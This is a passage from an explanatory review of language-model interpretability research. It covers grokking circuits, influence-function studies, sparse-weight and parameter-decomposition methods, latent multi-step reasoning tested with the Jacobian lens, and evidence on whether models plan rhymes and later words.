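Nanda and colleagues found the expected waves throughout the network. The matrix that turns MLP activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each k, with a remainder under 0.55% of the matrix's size. The formulas in step 2 explained 93–98% of the variation in the activations along these directions. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed simple products of sines and cosines at a single k.

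The researchers then replaced those 433 neurons with their formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, so the parts the explanation left out were slightly harmful noise. Removing the ten directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

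The same measurements showed that stored answers and the procedure coexisted during training. The network memorised its examples over the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, it built the trigonometric algorithm but did not visibly improve on new pairs. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, removed the memorised solution. A later account, summarised by Barez and colleagues, explains grokking as competition between two circuits that differ in how efficiently they use parameters. This account correctly predicted that a network could also lose its general solution after learning it, which is known as ungrokking.

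This explanation is unusually complete because the network is tiny, has one task with an exact mathematical answer, and has so few possible inputs that researchers can test every one. It still took a lot of manual work. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that transformers can learn either of two algorithms for even this task, "Clock", which resembles reading a clock, or "Pizza". This network shows that training can produce a general procedure with reusable intermediate results, since it uses the same summed angle for all 113 pairs with a given answer, but it doesn't show how large models do ordinary addition.

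### Which documents influence an answer

Researchers can look for signs that a large model has stored answers or procedures by examining which training documents made a response more likely. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues did this for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as "(7 − 4) \* 7", which the models solved in written steps.

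Retraining a model without each document would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect of document x with an influence function:

influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is its loss on the document, f is the log-probability of its response, and H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. The term −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ) estimates how the parameters would shift if the document counted slightly more in training, and ∇f(θ) measures how that shift would change f.

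The researchers ranked 5 million documents for each question and searched the top 500 for the answer. For the mathematical questions, they also counted separate documents that together contained all the steps.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

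The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents containing them ranked below the top 500. Explanations of how to solve such problems ranked highly. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

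Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents instead of retrieving solutions. Their evidence against simple retrieval is good, but the rankings covered only a sample of the pretraining data and only the MLP parameters, and they left out later fine-tuning. A rare document outside the sample could matter more than any document in it. Some of the correlation between questions also came from the format of the written steps, although control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show this correlation. Knowing that a model learned from worked examples also doesn't tell us what its parameters compute when it solves a new problem.

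*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments on models pretrained on sequences generated by explicit algorithms. Particular kinds of sequence improved particular algorithmic skills.

### Reading the weights directly

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) describes the ambitious hope of reading a network's weights like a computer program, which would explain the network's behavior on every input. Superposition makes this difficult because a weight attached to a neuron with several meanings also has several meanings.

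One response is to train models whose weights are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then cut each model down to the smallest part, or circuit, that could do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

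The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer creates one signal that marks any opening quote and another whose sign shows whether the quote is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

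Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit is general in that it works for lists with any contents, but it uses the average as a shortcut instead of counting brackets.

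Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They don't expect to fully explain the most capable models with sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many individual nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models.

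Parameter decomposition tries to find readable parts in a model that already exists. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction v from its input and writes one direction u to its output. The pieces must add up to the original matrix, and as few as possible should be necessary for any input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version of this method, but according to Goodfire, an interpretability company, such methods were too brittle and required too much compute to use beyond toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published later that year, introduced a more stable version.

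*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method also requires that removing any combination of the unnecessary pieces leave the output unchanged, and it searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most. For example, if two pieces add 5 and −5 to a score, removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would wrongly count them as unnecessary. Removing just one changes the score, which shows that the model was using them. Many of the resulting pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads, which suggests that a single head is often the wrong unit to interpret. The researchers also used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

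In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They tied each piece of a weight matrix to the activation features it reads or writes, and used the pieces to recover mechanisms behind the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. Recovering a known kind of circuit is a sensible first check, but it is easier than finding an unknown procedure in the weights and correctly predicting where it will fail, as Gao and colleagues did with brackets in their much smaller models.

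## Do models work through steps they do not write down?

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" straight after the Dallas prompt, without writing any intermediate steps. If it works out that Dallas is in Texas, it must do so within a single forward pass, so researchers have to look for that step in its activations.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for this prompt and grouped its features by meaning. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features then jointly raise the score of "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to features that promote "Austin", which bypasses the Texas features.

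The researchers then tested this graph on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The model therefore seems to work out the place and the kind of answer separately, since a single memorised link from the whole phrase to "Austin" would have no separate parts to suppress.

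The most direct evidence for the intermediate step is the swap described earlier, in which replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". The answer changed even though the prompt still contained "Dallas" and the shortcut presumably still favoured "Austin". The researchers made similar swaps with other places. Some places that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into the mechanism this prompt activates.

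On this prompt, the model seems to compute the answer in two steps and also recall it directly within the same forward pass. The swap shows that the two-step route can override direct recall at the strength the researchers used, but not whether direct recall alone would have produced "Austin".

### Questions that rule out a shortcut

Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so a model can easily learn to link them directly, without the intermediate step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore removed every test question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data. One of their questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, which requires a model to find the year, 1984, and then the host. The best models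 combined the two facts about 80% of the time when the unstated middle step was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test. The researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. No pretraining text could have contained the combination, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model put the facts together. The models failed when both facts were invented, but they could succeed when one was invented and the other was known from pretraining.

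This failure is harder to interpret than the success. A model may store a few invented facts learned in fine-tuning differently from facts that appeared in thousands of training documents. Limited depth could also explain the failure. If a model can retrieve the second fact only in its early layers, it would get the intermediate result too late to use it.

Newer models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, published in January 2026, tested models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required them to answer immediately. Nikola Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.

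| Model | Questions needing two facts | Questions needing three facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, so this ability doesn't improve with every release. Few texts are likely to link Tesla's age at death with radon, so memorisation is an implausible explanation for most of these successes. But the scores alone don't show what the models represented while producing their answers.

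### How the Jacobian lens works

Attribution graphs need a specially trained transcoder and a lot of manual grouping. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a way to look for intermediate steps that takes less work, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It labels a direction in the residual stream with the words that direction tends to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text.

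Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and token position t. If a researcher adds a small change δ to it, the remaining layers pass on the effect to the final vector at that position and at every later position t′. For a small enough change, the effect is proportional to the change:

change in h(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] δ

The matrix in square brackets is called a Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the amount by which the i-th number of the final vector changes for each unit of change in the j-th number of the earlier one. This matrix is different for every prompt and every pair of positions, so the method takes an average:

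J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. The result is one square matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers that follow. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix, applies the model's usual rescaling and converts the result into word scores with the unembedding matrix W_U:

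lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. Each row of W_U J(ℓ) is a direction corresponding to one token in the vocabulary, called that token's J-lens vector.

The average matters because a model can use a concept in one context without being about to name it. Suppose that a small push along some direction has these effects on two scores (the numbers are invented):

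| Context | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the legs of a web-spinning animal | 1 | 6 |
| A children's story about animals | 4 | 0 |
| A list of common fears | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

On the question about legs, the direction mostly promotes "eight", because later layers use it to find the number of legs. Averaged over contexts, it promotes "spider" more, and "spider" is the better label for what it represents.

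*J-Space* (2026) describes a small reproduction of this on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. Under the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21, ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, and was then replaced by words such as "legs" and "claws". The order fits a two-step computation, although the reproduction involved only reading the activations, not changing them.

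The J-space is the set of activations that can be written as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The limit is essential because a vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so without it J-lens vectors could probably reproduce any activation. The J-space part accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study. J-space readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, become meaningful at around 38% of the depth, and turn into predictions of the next token after about 92%.

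### Replacing one step with another

The lens finds words that an activation could lead the model to say. It's less obvious that the model should also use the same directions for steps it never says. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging one concept for another. They put the J-lens vectors of the two concepts into a matrix V, measured how much of each the activation h contained, and swapped the two amounts:

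c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts of the two vectors whose sum is closest to h, even when the vectors aren't at right angles. For example, if "spider" is (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0, 1, 0) and h is (5, 1, 7), the amounts are 5 and 1, and the swap turns h into (1, 5, 7). Everything outside the two directions, here the 7, stays the same.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the J-lens at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6". They also asked it in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the lens, and replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from the character for "big" to the one for "long". Similar swaps also changed planned rhymes.

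An intermediate step can also be a decision. One prompt included the model's past choices between A and B, ending with A, and a statement that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat that choice or switch, then reply with one letter. By the end of the prompt, the lens output included words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although both versions mentioned both strategies. Swapping the directions for these words reversed the model's choice in both versions.

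The researchers then ran the swap on 50 two-step factual prompts, replacing each original concept with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top choice became the answer that fitted the replacement. Swaps succeeded on 54% of prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer. The concept swap could also change the answer directly if the "spider" vector already contained some of the "8" vector, and the "ant" vector some of "6", but then both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

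Another test built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, for example, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into its J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of the variation, and a remainder. They then tried swapping each part on 90 prompts:

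| What the researchers swapped | Swaps that produced the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row tests whether the remainder acts through the J-space. Later layers might detect China in the remainder and write it back into the J-space. When the J-space part was held fixed to prevent this, nearly all of the remainder's effect disappeared. The J-lens selects directions with large average effects on the output, so some advantage for the J-space part isn't surprising. But a direction that merely disrupted the model would rarely produce the correct answer for a different country.

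The swaps still failed on 30–46% of the 50 prompts, likely in part because the lens has vectors only for single tokens, a limitation Barez and colleagues also note. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for longer words and names by averaging activations from text leading up to them. Replacing the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven one changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not produce this change.

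### Arithmetic without written steps

Arithmetic is a good test of longer chains because every intermediate value is known and the order of the steps is fixed. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) \* 2 + 7 =", and the model correctly answered 49. The intermediate values are 21 and 42. In the J-lens, 21, 42 and 49 were all absent from the first third of the network and then rose together. The number 21 reached the top rank at about 71% of the network's depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

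To check this order without the lens, the researchers averaged activations over many calculations that shared an intermediate value. They could then replace 21, for example, with another value by adding the difference between the two values' averages at a single layer. Replacing 21 changed the answer as predicted at around 71% of the depth but had no effect at much earlier or later layers. Replacing 42 worked at around 79%, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. So each number affected the answer at about the depth where it appeared in the lens.

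Experiments on Sonnet 4.5 show what the model does with these values. The researchers exchanged individual concepts and checked for the answer that the rest of the calculation would then give:

| Swap | Predicted calculation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

In each case, the predicted answer went from a negligible probability to the top choice. The first two swaps both introduced 63, but the model doubled it and added 7 when 63 replaced 21, and only added 7 when 63 replaced 42. If 63 simply pushed the model towards a particular output, both swaps should have led to the same answer.

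The word "doubled" doesn't appear in the prompt. The model seems to combine "\*" and "2" into a single operation before applying it to 21. The addition of 4 and 17 was much less visible. The lens showed its result, but swapping either 4 or 17 had practically no effect on the answer. This addition apparently happens outside the J-space, so the model may perform steps that the lens doesn't show. An attribution graph built from J-lens vectors was very incomplete, because most of the influence on the answer passed through parts of the activations that the lens couldn't match to words.

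A model can do simple arithmetic while writing about something else. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one depth and "seven" at a later one, although neither number appeared in the text. Without the instruction, the answer almost never appeared in the lens. With it, the answer ranked highly in 95% of trials, which fell to 72% when the model also had to concentrate on an unrelated concept, such as citrus fruits. This experiment only read the activations, so it is weaker evidence than the swaps.

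### What a model can do without its J-space

If models hold intermediate results in the J-space, removing its contents should damage multi-step answers more than ordinary text prediction. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't just stop the model from saying its answer. They ran three versions of the ablation, each on a different range of layers.

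The heaviest version reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-step factual questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. At most positions in ordinary text, it changed the model's predictions much less. These questions were part of a set of 14 tasks, and the damage across the set was uneven:

| Little or no damage under heavy ablation | Well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-step factual questions |
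| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Judging sentiment | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summarising and writing sonnets |

On school mathematics problems, the ablation hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer the same problems directly. This suggests that writing out steps helps because the model can reread intermediate results and has less need to hold them in the J-space.

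The right-hand column includes tasks that are not clearly reasoning, such as writing a sonnet and translating a sentence. Performance also fell on trivia questions, even though the researchers elsewhere list one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-space, but some trivia questions require the model to identify something from a description first. Multiple-choice questions may survive because recognising a good answer among several is easier than producing one. The ablation shows that the J-space matters most when the model has to infer something and base its output on that inference, and multi-step reasoning is only one case of this.

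A more controlled experiment kept the information the same and varied only the task. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish that never mentioned its language, followed by one of several questions or instructions. The researchers then exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space throughout the question:

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
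| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes, at the French sentence | Yes, at the French sentence |

Across eight passages, the model's answers almost always followed the swap when it had to identify the language or recall something about it. The swap hardly affected the other two tasks, although "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of the tasks. The model evidently has another representation of the language that is enough to keep writing in it. A word's presence in the lens therefore doesn't show that the model is using it for the current task.

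A test on line lengths found an even sharper difference. Models track how many characters a line contains to break it in the right place. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with line breaks, hardly any numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the first letter of the number of characters, numbers appeared at many positions, and the model answered "F" for a line in the forties. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to "S" but didn't change where the model broke lines when it continued the text. The model can therefore use the same count outside the J-space for a routine task and bring it into the J-space for a less usual one.

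### A shared working memory

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which many specialised brain processes share a small store of information. The claim about memory is the part of this comparison that helps explain how models answer questions. If one part of a network writes "China" in a common format, other parts can use it to find the capital, language or currency without each working out the country again.

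The model's weights provide some evidence for such a format. MLPs in the middle layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, while they amplified the outputs of individual neurons about as much as random directions. A small group of attention heads also copied J-space content between token positions. Ablating the top 1% of heads by this measure removed about a third of the lens's 25 highest-ranked words at the most affected layers, compared with 14% for random heads, but changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions. A single swap of France for China also changed the answers to several different questions, as one would expect if various parts of the model read the same representation.

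The capacity of this memory depends on how one counts. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but many of them are related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were present in the lens at any position, and only one or two at a single layer. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare this with estimates of three or four items for human working memory. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels in how the J-space shares information, but point out that it lacks the recurrent activity that sustains the brain's workspace.

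A transformer runs through its layers only once per token, so it can't refine a thought in the J-space indefinitely. Attention gives it another kind of memory by letting it retrieve what earlier layers computed at any previous token. Information that drops out of the J-space at one position may therefore still be available from another.

### Could France and Paris share a direction?

Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, examines a simpler explanation for the factual swaps. Neel Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic had invited the review. Take the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A model might represent both France and Paris with a shared direction for things French:

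France ≈ Frenchness + country

Paris ≈ Frenchness + capital city

"Champagne" could then supply the Frenchness and the question could supply "capital city", and adding them would give Paris without the model needing to identify France and then look up its capital. Swapping France for China would still change the answer to Beijing, because it would replace the Frenchness that both representations contain. The swap would look like evidence for a two-step computation even if the model had worked out both parts at the same time.

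Nanda doubts this explanation for Anthropic's models because of the difference in timing. If the swap worked only through a shared direction, exchanging Paris for Beijing should work about as well as exchanging France for China at the same layers, but in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, swapping the country worked considerably better. The arithmetic results are even harder to explain this way, because a shared direction might link a country to its capital, but it can't explain why introducing 63 leads to 133 in one place and 70 in another.

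With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using a lens fitted on 25 passages. The results were mixed:

| Experiment on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Intermediate concepts in another language | Reading and changing them both worked |
| Typing errors | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked highly |
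| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planned rhymes | Failed to replicate |
| Arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

The shared-direction explanation predicts the result on factual questions. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris that are related in this simple way. The failures on arithmetic and rhymes might be due to a weaker model or to mistakes in the experiment. Nanda still considers the main claim, that models have a working memory for intermediate results, convincingly established and independently replicated.

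It seems reasonable to conclude that some such memory exists. The evidence that models in general use it to chain facts or calculations is weaker, because the experiments that best rule out a shared direction come from Anthropic's own models. The Qwen results also show that two models can give the same correct answer to a two-step question but respond differently to the same swap, so a result from Claude doesn't necessarily apply to other models.

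The method may not suit small models. *J-Lens*, a report of a failed replication on GPT-2, found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. Fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 hardly changed this. The result is partly unsurprising, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token in most layers of Sonnet 4.5. They don't know how the J-space depends on a model's size.

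Newer versions of the lens are designed to reduce noise in its readings. *R-lens* changes how the method calculates effects backwards through the network, which makes the early layers more readable and reveals some concepts that the original misses. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, which adopts this change and also deals with token positions that contribute very noisy Jacobians. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. These weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also filters out words that appear for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it in place of the original.

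In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens, though Anthropic calls the work preliminary. A clearer reading of "France" would help researchers choose what to swap in a model like Qwen, but they would still have to make the swap to learn whether the model used "France" to produce "Paris".

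## Do models choose words before they reach them?

In the Dallas example, the model computes "Texas" as a step toward predicting the next word. Some texts seem to require preparing words further ahead. A poet who wants a line to rhyme usually has some idea of its last word before starting it, but a language model outputs only one token per forward pass.

A model could write a rhyming line by improvising, choosing each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Or it could plan, by representing a likely last word early and choosing the words in between to lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" when it took the most probable token at each step.

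### Rabbits at the line break

The attribution graph for "rabbit" suggested planning instead. In the graph, the word "it" activates features for its sound, and these activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line begins. The "rabbit" features then help promote "rabbit" six words later.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppression could only have an effect there, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active nowhere else. But the researchers could add "green" at any position, and adding it at later positions still had no effect. The "green" feature also responds to the word in many ordinary contexts, including misspellings, so the model seems to plan for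 a word using its normal representation of that word.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In a second graph, which traces the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" with "His hunger was a powerful habit", which ends in the other candidate word. If the model looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line, there would have been no reason for the earlier words "like a starving" to change.

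The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

These additions show that a word represented at the line break can shape a whole line, but they don't show how often the model represents one there without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan.

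### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

The Jacobian lens provides a test that doesn't depend on a transcoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a model the line "The soldier marched into the night," and the model completes the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already shows "fight". When the researchers replace "fight" with "light", the model ends the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

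In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda takes this as evidence that the model represents the last word and then works out which word would naturally come before it. That seems the most likely reading, but "morning" and "light" are also related in meaning, so the "light" direction might have raised the score of "morning" simply by association.

Nanda suggested that the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B may have failed because the model is weaker or because of an experimental mistake. Another possible explanation, based on other research on open models described below, is that some models may carry forward the sound of a rhyme without choosing a word.

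### Preparing for later words or leaving useful traces

Activations often contain information about words several positions ahead, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model is planning. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two possible explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict later ones. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and some of this also happens to be useful later.

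Pre-caching is possible because training minimises the sum of the losses at all positions:

total loss = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

What the model computes at position 3 affects the loss at that position, ℓ₃, and, through attention, every later loss. Training therefore rewards a computation at position 3 even if it lowers only ℓ₉. Wu and colleagues removed this reward with "myopic training". Later positions can still use what earlier ones computed, but training no longer adjusts those earlier computations to reduce later losses.

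The first test used an artificial task that favours pre-caching. The model reads random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. At each position it usually has to output the current number, but with probability p it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. Computing sin(10x) for the current number does not help at that position. With p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that the model will never need it. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to compute it anyway, and their scaled loss was 0.096. Myopic ones had a loss of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

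Ordinary text gave a very different result. The researchers trained three versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters:

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of access to earlier positions, so breadcrumbs can account for nearly all of that benefit at this size. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. It trained simple probes to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the activations of Gemma 2, an open Google model, and found that pre-cached features contributed less to these predictions than features that help directly with the next token.

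This doesn't show that small models can't plan. If a sentence is going to end in "an accountant", representing "accountant" early helps the model choose "an" over "a" as the next token, so myopic training would reward that too. Experiments on the words leading up to the planned word are a better test of planning, because planning, as in the rabbit example, is about what a computation does, while pre-caching is about why training produced it.

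### Does the later word change the earlier ones?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if it meets two conditions. Forward planning means an internal representation of a later word causes the model to output that word. Backward planning means the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word. For example, a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and this representation might later cause it to output "Austin". That would be forward planning, but it would be backward planning only if the representation also helped produce the "is" in between. This is unlikely, because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

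Five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, completed prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The smallest two always continued with "a". The 14-billion-parameter model gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and its attribution graphs contained features for words like "accountant". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in some of the smaller models. Multiplying random features didn't help.

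Most of the "accountant" direction's influence on "an" passes through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an", rather than directly raising the word's score. When the researchers repeated the interventions with all the other features held fixed, the effects were much weaker. The models also planned in sentences like "Now there is 1", where the verb has to agree with a number that the model hasn't yet written. This is evidence against the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, because it is hard to see "is 1" as one word.

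The same models planned much less in couplets. The largest produced exact rhymes about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, it used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is good evidence of forward planning. They then removed the last word from second lines written with and without this replacement, and steered the model towards the new rhyme as it supplied a new ending. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the earlier words in the second line had done little to prepare for it.

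In the attribution graphs, when Qwen-3 nears the end of the second line, it attends back to the end of the first and retrieves the sound it has to match. It represents that sound with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. If Qwen 3.6 27B works similarly, a lens that looks for whole words at the line break could easily miss the rhyme.

### Where open models keep the rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion. In one of their couplets, "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" is followed by "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete the second line. In all 23 models, the new endings matched the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line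 must have been leading towards it.

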